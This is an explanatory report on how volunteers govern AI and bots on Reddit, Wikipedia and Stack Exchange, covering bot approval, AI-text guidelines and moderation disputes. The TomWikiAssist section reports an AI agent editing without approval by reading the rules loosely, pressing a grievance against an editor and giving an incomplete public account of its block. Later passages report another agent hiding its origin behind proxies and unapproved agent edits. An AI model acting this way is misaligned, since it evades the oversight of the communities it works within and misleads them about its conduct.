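The Foundation had paused the project by 11 June. It said it had not scrapped the idea and would return to the subject. It is unclear what has happened to the summaries since. The Foundation still has a reason to try something similar. According to MediaWiki's *Reader Experiments*, it can no longer count on a steady flow of readers because of chatbots and social media.

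### Why the editors got further

The Wikimedia Foundation controls Wikipedia's servers just as Reddit controls its own, and it could have launched the summaries over everyone's objections. Ownership therefore only partly explains who can switch off an AI feature. The two owners also had different things to lose. Reddit sells advertising, and in November 2026 it began testing advertisements in its search results. Its AI search also shows products, some with links to shops. If many communities could switch off its AI features, Reddit would have fewer places to show advertisements and products. The Foundation relies on donations, and a pause mainly meant a delay.

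The editors also had the advantage of timing, because it is much easier to persuade an organisation to delay a trial than to withdraw a product. They heard about the summaries before launch, on a public page where staff were asking for their views. The moderators complained when Reddit Answers was already running, in a subreddit where staff could reply but had not put a decision up for discussion.

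Ignoring the editors could have caused serious problems. They write and maintain the articles that the summaries would have condensed. A small group of administrators can also change code that runs on every page of their edition, so they could have tried to hide the feature themselves. Reddit's moderators do valuable work too, but they have no access to the site's code, and the user agreement allows the company to remove them.

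This one pair of cases is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. If the Foundation had launched the summaries quietly and readers had used them for a year, the editors might have had no more success than the moderators. Reddit also yielded to complaints about the error, although it kept the decision about the feature for itself.

### When the Foundation overruled its volunteers

Wikipedia's editors have less formal power over the Foundation than the pause suggests. In 2014 the Foundation introduced Media Viewer, non-AI software that showed an enlarged picture over the article instead of on a separate page. Many editors disliked it. Editors of the German Wikipedia voted to switch it off by default, and in August an administrator changed the site's code to do so.

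Foundation staff reversed the change. They then locked the page containing the code with a new level of protection, superprotect, which even administrators could not override. Hundreds of editors signed a letter of protest. Staff lifted the lock on the German page later that month, and in November 2015 the Foundation removed superprotect from its software.

The volunteers' veto is thus a custom that the Foundation can override. In the superprotect dispute, the volunteers voted and carried out the result with their own tools, but the Foundation, which owns the servers, still prevailed for as long as it was willing to put up with the anger. The Foundation could still build another lock after abolishing superprotect, but the abolition suggested that using one had harmed it. The memory of that dispute may help explain why the Foundation backed down so quickly in 2025.

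Still, a custom can matter a good deal, because it gives editors who expect to win a reason to object and staff who expect objections a reason to ask first. It is weakest when the owner is under pressure, for example if falling readership persuades the Foundation that it cannot wait for agreement.

### A scale of powers

Volunteers may have anything from a right to complain about a platform's AI to a right to forbid it. The table lists six levels of influence, from weakest to strongest.

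| Power | What volunteers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Tell staff about a bad output and wait | Moderators' complaints about Reddit Answers |
| Label | Warn readers while the output stays up | The notice in r/familymedicine; the planned "verified" label on Wikipedia |
| Opt-out | Keep a feature off their own pages | Reddit's scheme for showing subreddits in other feeds; Meta AI in Facebook groups |
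| Configure | Decide how a feature behaves in their community | Reddit's Rules Hub |
| Approve beforehand | Keep a system from starting until they have reviewed it | Bots on English Wikipedia |
| Veto | Stop a feature across the site, whatever its owner wants | None by right; German editors tried in 2014 |

In 2024 Meta's AI assistant began answering questions in some Facebook groups, including questions that nobody else had answered within an hour. Group administrators, who are usually ordinary users, could turn it off. If Reddit had offered the same control, the moderators of r/familymedicine could have removed the links as soon as they learned of them, without waiting for staff.

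Reporting and labelling do not meet the condition of power, because the platform still decides whether the output stays. Reddit's moderators did not even have a button for flagging a bad answer and had to complain in a public forum. Their pinned notice could warn people who visited the subreddit's main page, but someone who arrived at a single post from a search engine might never see it.

An opt-out is the lowest level at which volunteers can act for themselves, and its effect depends heavily on whether the feature is on by default. If it is on until someone objects, a community with one busy moderator may have it for months without anyone deciding to keep it. The scale is not perfectly ordered, since a long menu of settings is worth less than a plain opt-out if none of them turns the feature off. Rules Hub avoids this problem because, as Horne reports, moderators don't have to use it at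 all.

Requiring approval before launch protects the first reader as well as later ones. An opt-out would have helped r/familymedicine only after someone had seen the kratom advice. Wikipedia's editors require approval for bots but have no equivalent rule that binds the Foundation's own features. The summaries were in effect refused approval, but formally the Foundation had asked for comments and then changed its mind.

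### The case against local vetoes

Platforms have good reasons to resist giving volunteers a veto. The moderators who would use it are not the people the feature is meant to serve, and a few of them, who need not be elected, could decide for millions of readers. Wikipedia's most active editors, for example, are not the readers who struggle with a difficult article. Most responses from the browser test were favourable. The Foundation's planned trial was short and optional, and stopping it meant losing evidence that could have shown whether the objections were right.

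A site is also confusing to use if it works differently from one community to the next. Reddit made a similar argument about access when it stopped moderators from making public communities private at will. According to Tech.co, the company's vice-president of community said that public communities "should remain accessible to all". Central control can also be safer. If every subreddit controlled its own AI, a correction to medical answers might reach only the subreddits whose moderators had accepted it.

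These arguments are much weaker against an opt-out that covers only a community's own pages than against a veto over the whole site. If r/familymedicine had turned off the links below its posts, readers could still have asked Reddit Answers their questions, and staff could still have corrected the tool across the site. The moderators would only have stopped the company from placing medical advice where it appeared to come from them.

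Readers' approval is also weak evidence that a summary is accurate. The people who answered the Foundation's question had chosen to install the extension and open a summary, and they said whether it was useful, not whether it was correct. In an earlier test, the Foundation found that the eight participants trusted the machine-written text highly. That is encouraging if the text is right, but it also means that readers may miss mistakes.

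The complaint that moderators are unelected is harder to answer. An opt-out would give a subreddit's moderators new power over what members see, and they might use it because they dislike AI or want to protect their own standing. A platform could require a member vote before a permanent opt-out, but let moderators immediately hide the feature for a few days when it gives dangerous advice. Reddit could still abolish the opt-out, but it would have to do so openly.

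## How Wikipedia approves and blocks bots

Wikipedia's editors have much firmer control over one another's bots than over the Wikimedia Foundation's features. Anyone who wants a program to edit articles on the English edition needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers that has existed in some form since 2004. In 2014 bots made about 15% of the edits across all of Wikipedia's language editions, as Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) note in *Even Good Bots Fight*.

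Most of these bots are much simpler than a language model and do repetitive jobs, such as repairing links or undoing obvious vandalism. Wikipedia's bot policy does not cover formal work by the developers of MediaWiki, the software behind the site, so the Foundation did not need the group's permission for its AI summaries.

### From request to approval

The person who will run the bot, called the operator, starts by filing a public request. It should describe exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a human will check its edits. It should also link to discussions in which editors agreed they wanted the job done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work.

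Members of the group then check whether the bot is harmless and useful, and whether it does only what editors have agreed to. Anyone else can comment or ask questions. Agreement among a few people on a little-read page has often broken down once more editors heard about it, so the group often asks operators to notify the people a bot would affect.

The next step is usually a short trial, in which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. The group decides how long the trial lasts. Trials are better at exposing common faults than rare ones. If a bot gets one edit in twenty wrong, a trial of 50 edits has a 92% chance of including at least one mistake. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the chance is only about 40%. At the customary limit of twenty edits a minute, a bot with that lower error rate would make 288 mistakes if it ran all day.

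If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot only for the task in the request. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need further approval to remove deleted files. The group can skip the trial when the task is simple and uncontroversial, especially if it already trusts the operator.

A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can grant special permissions to other accounts, then gives the bot its "flag". The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, which editors watch for problems. A bot therefore gets less routine scrutiny once approved, although its edits stay in each page's public history.

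Some tasks are very unlikely to get approval. Bots that run unsupervised should not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. A bot might "correct" an old spelling inside a quotation, and nobody can list every such case in advance. Editors can make an exception if the operator shows that there will be no false positives, or if they knowingly accept some, as they have with bots that undo vandalism.

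### Complaints and blocks

The operator remains responsible for the bot after approval, and must answer complaints promptly and civilly and repair any damage. An editor who notices a minor fault is supposed to contact the operator. If the fault is serious, the editor can use the stop button that many bots have on their user page. If there is no button, or the operator does not respond, the editor can ask an administrator to block the account.

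Administrators can block an unapproved bot without prior discussion. They still use blocks against newer systems, including an AI agent described in The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

Blocking a bot does not settle whether it should be allowed to run. Editors who think a bot has lost the community's support can ask for a review of its approval on a public noticeboard, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of approval. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over bot operators, so complaints about their conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

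### Addbot's thirty-second task

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a request that went smoothly. It concerned the links in an article's margin to articles on the same subject in other languages, such as the one from "Japan" to the French "Japon". Each article used to carry its own hidden list of these links, and dozens of bots kept the lists up to date. Wikipedia's editors then moved the links to Wikidata, a shared database, and the old lists became clutter.

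On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of the Berlin-based organisation Wikimedia Deutschland, asked for permission to run a new task on his bot, Addbot, the 32nd he had proposed for it. The bot would check whether Wikidata already had an entry for a Wikipedia article, find the links stored there and delete them from the article's text. Within two days, members of the Bot Approvals Group had discussed the request and approved a full run.

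Their approval covered only English Wikipedia. Shoreland also got permission from many other language editions, and global approval for those too small to run their own process. He kept a public page that showed where the bot had permission and when it would run.

Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia, or about five a minute, without any major objection. Two days was probably enough for the review because the hard question, whether the links should move to Wikidata, was already settled. The group mainly had to decide whether Addbot would do what Shoreland described, and the bot could check that a link was safe to delete.

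### Why the rules exist

*The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes a quick approval in December 2006 that turned out less well. Wikipedia's discussion pages are ordinary pages that anyone can edit, so an unsigned comment leaves readers unsure who wrote it and when. An editor called Hagerman built HagermanBot to add the missing signatures. The only other editor who took part in the review was a member of the Bot Approvals Group, who asked for a demonstration and a technical detail, then approved the bot about 24 hours later.

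HagermanBot signed 790 comments on its first day. Some people found this embarrassing because it gave them no time to add a signature themselves. An editor called Sensemaker preferred to type signatures by hand, but the bot did not recognise them and kept adding a second one. Hagerman agreed to exempt Sensemaker, then changed his mind when another editor pointed out that the hand-typed signatures did not show the time.

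Wikipedia's guideline supported Hagerman's defenders, and people had long added missing signatures by hand. But they did it occasionally, sometimes days later, while the bot did it immediately and to everyone. Many editors who had tolerated people adding signatures objected when the bot did it. The group had approved a task that looked routine without finding out how people would feel about a machine enforcing it without exception.

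Rich Farmbrough, another editor, thought Hagerman was right about the guideline but should let people opt out anyway, because bots ought to behave better than people. Hagerman agreed the next day. Farmbrough later created a general opt-out, an invisible marker that editors can put on a page to keep bots off it. The marker works only if the operator has programmed the bot to check for it. The Bot Approvals Group made this check a condition of approval for many bots and turned down some requests that did not meet it. Wikipedia's current policy merely encourages an opt-out for bots that deliver notices and newsletters.

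BetacommandBot caused a more serious dispute. It enforced Wikipedia's rules on copyrighted images by tagging those that lacked the right documentation. Uploaders generally had seven days to fix the problem or risk losing the image. The bot tagged tens of thousands of images, and many of the people it notified were new to Wikipedia and had questions.

The Arbitration Committee took up the case in 2008. Its draft findings, in *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision* on the Wikipedia mirror Knowledge (XXG), state that the operator, Betacommand, had used the bot for several tasks it wasn't approved for. In February 2008, Betacommand had also made it post about 50 notices on another user's page about images unrelated to that user, and admitted this was retaliation for criticism. There was an opt-out list, but anyone who joined it was supposed to "lose the right to complain about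 the bots themselves".

The committee's mild ruling required Betacommand to stay civil, keep the bot within policy and avoid further misconduct, according to the *Arbitration report* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The committee also urged Betacommand to be more responsive to questions and asked the community to consider whether the approvals group should change its procedures. During the voting, six arbitrators supported the main remedy and four supported a version that would also have required an opt-out, according to The Signpost's report of 7 April 2008.

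One arbitrator was uneasy about relying on the approvals group for policy decisions, since its members' role was to check the technical side. Other editors had similar worries. In a March 2008 discussion in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5* (2008), one described a perceived gulf between the group and the wider community, and frustration that nobody knew how to get a disputed bot reviewed. He thought this was one reason the case had reached the committee.

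The group also had trouble choosing its members. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that it tried letting people nominate themselves, but ended the trial in February 2008 after a member who had joined this way hastily approved a bot that broke policy. From April, candidates appeared on the page where editors vote on new administrators, so that more people would see them. Today candidates must advertise on several noticeboards, and an uninvolved bureaucrat closes the discussion after seven days.

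In June 2009, the Arbitration Committee more clearly separated the community's job from the approvals group's. Editors had been fighting over whether dates in articles should be links, and some wanted to remove the links in bulk. The committee ruled that the links should not be removed in bulk until the community had approved a process for it, and that any bots involved must then run as the approvals group allowed. It sanctioned 21 editors, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2009). Under the current policy, a request can also fail because the operator cannot show that editors want the task, however good the program is.

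### When a bot goes missing

Blocking a faulty bot also stops any useful work it was doing. If Wikipedia could not manage without the bot, administrators might hesitate to block it. One important bot broke down several times in 2011, which gave some idea of how much it mattered.

ClueBot NG was among the most active anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days to weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and compared how quickly bad edits were removed with and without the bot.

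The average time before an edit was reverted (undone by restoring an earlier version) almost doubled during the outages. A smaller share of the edits made in those periods was reverted at first, but other editors and bots eventually made up the difference. Wikipedia therefore had enough people and tools to replace the bot, though readers saw vandalism for longer.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants volunteers to be able to switch a system off, but it is based on four outages of one bot. The researchers did not choose when the bot broke, so the amount of vandalism may have differed for other reasons. Outages of a few weeks also cannot show whether volunteers would have kept up the extra work for a year.

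### Whether the bots were fighting

Tsvetkova and colleagues raised doubts about whether Wikipedia had its bots under control. They examined reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans three times. Pairs of bots tended to revert each other back and forth, sometimes over several years. The researchers concluded that even bots meant to help the encyclopedia could end up in long, pointless fights, and blamed the lack of a formal way for operators to coordinate.

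The comparison of 105 reverts with three sounds worse than it is, as the researchers recognised, because bots make far more edits than people do and reverts made up a smaller share of their edits. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between languages, a job Wikidata later took over. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed this conflict had already stopped by the time they published.

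Geiger and Halfaker (2017) doubted that much of the reverting between bots was conflict. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016, using a list of 6,522 past and present bot accounts. These reverts made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles.

Geiger and Halfaker reasoned that two bots in conflict would respond to each other quickly and repeatedly on the same page. They found that the median bot-on-bot revert in articles came 62 days after the original edit, and 138 days after it on English Wikipedia. Of 244,793 bot-on-bot reverts in English articles, 93.2% were the only one between that pair of bots on that article. Tsvetkova and colleagues had followed each pair of bots over time rather than page by page, so two bots that cleaned up after each other on many different articles could appear to be in conflict.

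An unanswered revert can still be a mistake, so Geiger and Halfaker read individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing. They grouped similar cases by the notes that bots leave with their edits and checked random samples of each group by hand. Some cases were real conflicts, but the overwhelming majority were routine maintenance, such as removing a link that had become redundant or updating a page because editors had changed a rule.

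The two papers studied somewhat different things. Bot-on-bot reverts in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, the year of the Wikidata cleanup, so the later paper's totals include much harmless work that the earlier one could not have counted. But reverts were already slow before the cleanup. In 2008 the median time to revert on English Wikipedia was 26 days, which doesn't look much like a fight either. Halfaker was not a neutral outsider, since he worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, but he and his co-author published their data and code so others could check them.

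Geiger and Halfaker's argument is more convincing. Their paper also shows the limits of a public log. Tsvetkova and colleagues could see every revert, but they could not learn from the log that Shoreland and people like him had permission to make such changes, or why they wanted to. Someone who knew Wikipedia could find that out from the request pages. An outsider given a complete record of an AI system's output could misread it just as easily.

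### Could volunteers license an answer generator?

Reviewers could describe a correct Addbot edit in a sentence. An answer generator such as Reddit Answers takes almost any question, and nearly everything it writes depends on context. Wikipedia does not trust unsupervised bots with that kind of work. A platform could still let moderators approve some uses of the generator and refuse others. The moderators of a medical subreddit, for example, might approve links to existing discussions but refuse generated advice about doses. Reddit has already held back its AI links on some sensitive topics, so it can presumably filter by subject to some extent, though the filter will sometimes let through a question it should have blocked.

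A trial would also take much more work. If one answer in a thousand were dangerous, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each. They might have to start again whenever the company replaced the underlying model. Wikipedia's policy sensibly lets operators fix small faults freely but requires them to discuss larger changes first. That rule would work on a commercial platform only if the company told volunteers about new models before using them.

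Wikipedia's exception for anti-vandalism bots may be a better precedent than Addbot. Editors allow those bots to make some mistakes because they remove a lot of vandalism and a wrongly deleted sentence is easy to restore. Volunteers could likewise agree on a tolerable error rate for an answer generator. They could set a higher rate for film recommendations than for questions about children's medicine, because a parent can't simply undo giving a child the wrong dose.

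Reddit could easily name an employee responsible for its answer generator, but it would be harder to give that employee the control and accountability of a Wikipedia bot operator. The operator is another editor, who can usually fix the bot and who risks losing approval for it. Reddit's employee might be unable to change the model alone, and would answer to a manager rather than to the moderators. Still, a contact who had to reply within a day would be better than complaining in a public forum and hoping that staff notice. Naming someone may not be enough, though. Everyone knew who ran BetacommandBot, and it still took a committee with power over the operator to deal with the behaviour.

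Public logs would also work fairly well for AI text that appears beneath a public post. The company could record each version of the text and the comments used to generate it, and let moderators search the record. Questions that people type into a search box are more sensitive, because they may reveal an illness or a crime. The company could give moderators a sample of these with personal details removed, which would help them find common faults but might leave out a rare answer that hurt somebody.

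An answer generator differs most from a bot in how its mistakes can be reversed. An editor who reverts a bad edit restores the previous version of the page for the next reader. A generated answer may have no previous version to restore, and the same fault can come back. The nearest equivalent would be a control that blocks answers to a type of question until staff have fixed the fault and moderators have tested the result. This should be technically simple, and readers could read the original comments in the meantime, much as Wikipedia's editors went back to removing vandalism by hand.

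Reddit could build all of this and still leave moderators with less power over AI than Wikipedia's editors have over bots. Wikipedia's editors can use a marker to request that bots stay off a page. Compliance is voluntary, but operators respect the marker because the approvals group can refuse permission to a bot that ignores it, and an administrator can block one that runs anyway. Reddit could offer its moderators the same marker for AI answers, but they could not refuse the AI permission to run if the company stopped respecting the marker.

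## Wikipedia's rules for AI-written text and AI agents

The Bot Approvals Group can review a bot only if its operator applies. After ChatGPT's release, anyone could paste a machine-written article into Wikipedia under their own account without applying, and no rule specifically addressed this. The Wikimedia Foundation left the problem to the editors, as it usually does with policy.

### Learning to spot AI text

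In December 2023, several editors on Wikipedia's Discord chat server noticed that some odd articles had features in common. The articles used phrases such as "stands as a testament", ended with a conclusion and sometimes had a section explaining why the subject was important. The editors set up WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that finds and removes AI text that breaks the site's rules. This account of the project's origins comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of IEEE Spectrum's interview with co-founder Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI.

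The signs of AI-written text changed as the models did. In 2023 and early 2024, stock phrases made ChatGPT's writing easy to spot. By 2025 the group was looking more at structure, such as the overuse of lists of three, which is weak evidence unless it appears with other signs. Volunteers also look at behaviour. Someone who produces five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes probably generated them with AI.

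The group publishes what it has learned in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, with real examples from the site. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists some of these signs, including curly quotation marks, frequent use of "moreover" and promotional words such as "breathtaking". The guide is advice, not policy, and it cautions that people write like this too, since language models learned from human writing. The Decoder reports that the group considers automatic detectors better than guessing but no substitute for human judgement. Someone who wants to avoid detection can also use the guide, by telling a model to avoid everything on it.

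### Deleting it quickly

A chatbot can write a Wikipedia article in seconds, but deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete some AI-written pages immediately. The rule covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that apparently nobody reviewed properly, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*.

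A page can qualify for speedy deletion if it contains words the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", but not merely because its style is suspicious. It can also qualify if it cites a paper that does not exist or has nothing to do with the subject. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article.

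This is a good rule for volunteers to enforce because they can check for carelessness much more reliably than they can detect AI. But it catches only careless users, so someone who removes the chatbot's greeting and cites real, relevant papers may escape it even if the papers do not support the article. By June 2026, Wikipedia's information page on large language models described this kind of deletion as exceptional because its criteria seldom apply.

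### Why earlier drafts failed

Editors found it much harder to agree on a general rule. A proposed Wikipedia policy on large language models would have allowed AI text if the editor checked it by hand and disclosed which model had produced it. Anyone could have removed text that broke the rule. The proposal never gained enough agreement to pass.

Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blamed such failures on trying to settle a large, complicated subject all at once, according to Vucense. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports that contributors agreed Wikipedia needed rules but found the drafts too vague or too rigid.

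Wikipedia editors eventually started with a narrow guideline, which took effect on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025). Its only instruction was that language models should not be used to generate new articles from scratch, so it did not cover AI text added to existing articles. A proposal to replace it with a more substantial guideline failed, but the recorded outcome was that editors wanted better guidelines in the same spirit.

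Lebleu could build on that. Administrators were also receiving more and more reports about language models. Lebleu told 404 Media that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were turning to genuine worry.

### The guideline of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, editors adopted a new guideline that Lebleu had proposed with help from AI Cleanup. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports the vote as 40 to 2, while Vucense reports it as 44 to 2. Support was about 95% on either count, but only a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's editors voted.

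Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

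According to the information page, the first exception covers only spelling, punctuation and small fixes such as splitting an overlong sentence. That page is not policy, though, and the word "refinements" could cover more. An editor who has a chatbot smooth out a clumsy paragraph might reasonably believe this is allowed and still get a complaint. Editors can also use a chatbot to look for repetition in a long article or suggest ideas, because neither use puts the chatbot's text in the article.

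The guideline also notes that some people naturally write like a language model. Editors need more than stylistic evidence to justify sanctions, and should consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has recently done. The text itself has less protection. According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote it can act against it without finding a false statement. Anyone who wants to keep or restore the text has to show that it complies with policy.

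As of June 2026, Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors undo a series of edits by a known AI user without reviewing each one. Editors must first agree on a public noticeboard that the removal is appropriate, unless the user is blocked for AI use, inactive, or willing to have their edits cleaned up. A blocked user gets time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-written.

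If the user is the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting it. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the case and deletes the article if nobody has objected. Any editor can restore removed material, but must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

This saves volunteers a great deal of work. If someone added AI text to 300 articles and each took ten minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 50 hours. Under the guideline, volunteers can remove all of the text and leave the checking to anyone who wants to restore a passage. They will also remove some accurate material, which may be lost if nobody cares enough to restore it.

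### TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia editors encountered an AI agent two weeks before the March guideline. The account, TomWikiAssist, began editing in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and created several articles, including one on Long Bets. Volunteers initially accepted some of its changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

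Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a company that makes financial modelling software, operated the agent. He had asked it to contribute to articles it found "interesting", then stopped watching closely after the first few edits, according to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026). He thought some of its articles were quite strange.

Around 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and an editor, SecretSpectre, left a standard warning. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. In a blog post, *Being Flagged* (Tom, 2026), it conceded that it should have had the notice from the start. It also claimed to check its citations against databases of papers, and pointed out that SecretSpectre had not checked them.

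One editor tried to halt the agent by triggering its model's safety features, and it stopped posting. Lebleu, who is also an administrator, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, regardless of whether its citations were accurate.

Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the account's discussion page what the agent's purpose had been. Blocked users can usually still post there, and the agent answered at length. It named its operator and said he had set a general direction while it had chosen the articles. Nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live.

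An editor tried again to halt the agent and failed. The Wikipedian reports that this editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. The agent then posted a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of using the slur "clanker", an insult for robots. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. Because the agent was blocked, it could not take the complaint to the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. An administrator responded by removing its access to its own discussion page.

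On 12 March the agent published *The Interrogation* (Tom, 2026), which called the block fair but left out the complaint. It also posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (Tom, 2026), the agent admitted it had known that a bot account needed approval before editing autonomously. It had instead used an ordinary user account, reading the rules in a way that let it keep editing.

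These posts are not very reliable evidence of why the agent acted as it did. According to one, the agent had been editing for weeks before the block, but other accounts put its first edits only days earlier. Jacobs also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), so the blog may not have been the agent's idea. As one editor pointed out, Wikipedia would have to respond the same way to a person pretending to be an agent.

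### The agent that did not answer

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like an ordinary person's. The account became inactive after the report, and an administrator blocked it.

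Wikipedia's bot rules work best when a program is fast and repetitive and its operator answers questions. An agent can work much more slowly. One that edited every half hour, day and night, would make 1,440 edits in 30 days while staying far below the customary limit of twenty a minute. Only its round-the-clock activity would look unusual, and its operator could easily schedule nightly breaks.

In a long discussion that began in mid-February, some editors argued that the existing rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. They were probably right that unapproved agents are not allowed, but a ban does not help anyone notice an agent that edits like a person and never discloses what it is. According to ForkLog, Lebleu acknowledged that editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist, because other agents have good reason to hide.

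A block is also a weaker remedy when nobody knows who the operator is, because the operator can open another account and editors have nobody to ask for an explanation or for help repairing the damage. TomWikiAssist did name its operator, but this also caused a problem, because Wikipedia forbids revealing an editor's real identity and editors could not tell at the time whether the name was correct.

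English Wikipedia does not appear to have adopted a separate rule for agents since. An editor quoted by ForkLog complained that earlier proposals on agents and language models had either failed or been greatly weakened. In June 2026 the information page still relied on the general rule, telling editors not to use language models for unapproved bot-like editing "or anything approaching" it. The page also said that Wikipedia is not a testing ground for developing language models.

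On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that AI agents that it believed were run by OpenAI had made unapproved edits to its wikis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Almost all the edits involved testing, and none were on pages visible to general readers. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

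Volunteers may need this kind of help from staff to connect scattered edits to one operator, because they normally cannot inspect traffic to the Foundation's servers. The Foundation published a list of the edits it had found, which at least let volunteers examine them.

Rules also differ between languages because each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own. Lebleu told 404 Media that the German edition had adopted a policy similar to the English one some months earlier. In March, a Foundation spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo said that other editions were still discussing the subject.

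### The case against the ban

The ban keeps some useful work out of Wikipedia. The Wikipedian judged the agent's article on Long Bets a competent summary, but Wikipedia now redirects readers looking for it to another page. Jacobs argued that Wikipedia was missing important material that an agent could supply, and he called the editors' response an overreaction. The ban will exclude more useful work as models make fewer mistakes.

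Editors mainly argue that someone has to check AI-written text, and that the person who generated it often has not. According to the information page, an article that is 90% right and 10% false is still a serious problem for an encyclopedia. A volunteer can quickly confirm that a cited paper exists, but may have to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence.

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models made things up less often but that the problem remained "very, very bad", according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He thought agents could still help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

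Some editors also value human authorship for its own sake. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes Barkeep49, an influential editor, who said it was important to Wikipedians and hoped readers would come to see its advantages. Better AI models would not remove this objection, because it depends on what an encyclopedia is for. Readers who only want a correct date may not share this view.

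Another objection is that only honest people will obey the rule. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* notes doubts about whether editors can enforce it. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI agent and lost its account within days, which gives other operators a reason not to disclose their agents. The failed proposal to allow checked and disclosed AI text would have given honest users more reason to disclose their use of AI.

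A rule can still be useful even if some people evade it, because many people who paste in AI text probably mean well and will stop when they learn it is forbidden. If editors catch someone who continues, they can now also remove that person's earlier AI edits. These measures do little to stop an AI agent that edits gradually without anyone suspecting it.

The ban can also hurt people who have not used AI. In a forum discussion, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of using AI in an article they had mostly written. The Arbitration Committee and the Foundation both turned down their complaint.

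The same editor describes another case, in which a contributor to an article on Fern Cave, a site in California sacred to the Modoc people, had to deny four times that they had used AI. Someone had also put invisible text in the discussion to catch a chatbot drafting the contributor's replies, but it caught nothing. The editor adds that several people reportedly left the German Wikipedia after similar accusations.

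This is one side of a continuing dispute, but it resembles what Gilbert saw at AskHistorians. The March guideline's warning about style should prevent some of these accusations if the editors who enforce the ban follow it. It helps less for people whose text has already been removed, who may have to defend every sentence to get it restored.

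## The Stack Exchange moderation strike of 2023

The Wikimedia Foundation left Wikipedia's editors to write their own rules about AI text. Stack Exchange's communities had much the same freedom at first, and by April 2023, 18 of nearly 180 had banned AI-written answers. At the end of May, the company that runs the network told moderators to stop enforcing the bans in almost every case. A week later, many of them began a strike that lasted nine weeks.

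### How the bans lost their force

After ChatGPT appeared, newcomers to Stack Exchange began posting its answers, often with little checking, to earn reputation points quickly. Many regular contributors considered this spam, and some on the English Language & Usage site also thought it unfair to people who wrote their own answers. The company initially supported bans on such answers and let Stack Overflow's moderators suspend people for a first offence.

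Stack Exchange changed its approach on 29 May 2023. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company sent moderators a private instruction, then published a conflicting policy the next day. People called the private instruction the "self-admission policy" because moderators could do little about a suspect post unless its author admitted using AI. Under the instruction, they also had to decline other users' reports of AI-written posts. The company did not let moderators publish the instruction, so they could not explain to their communities why they were declining those reports.

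### The company's case

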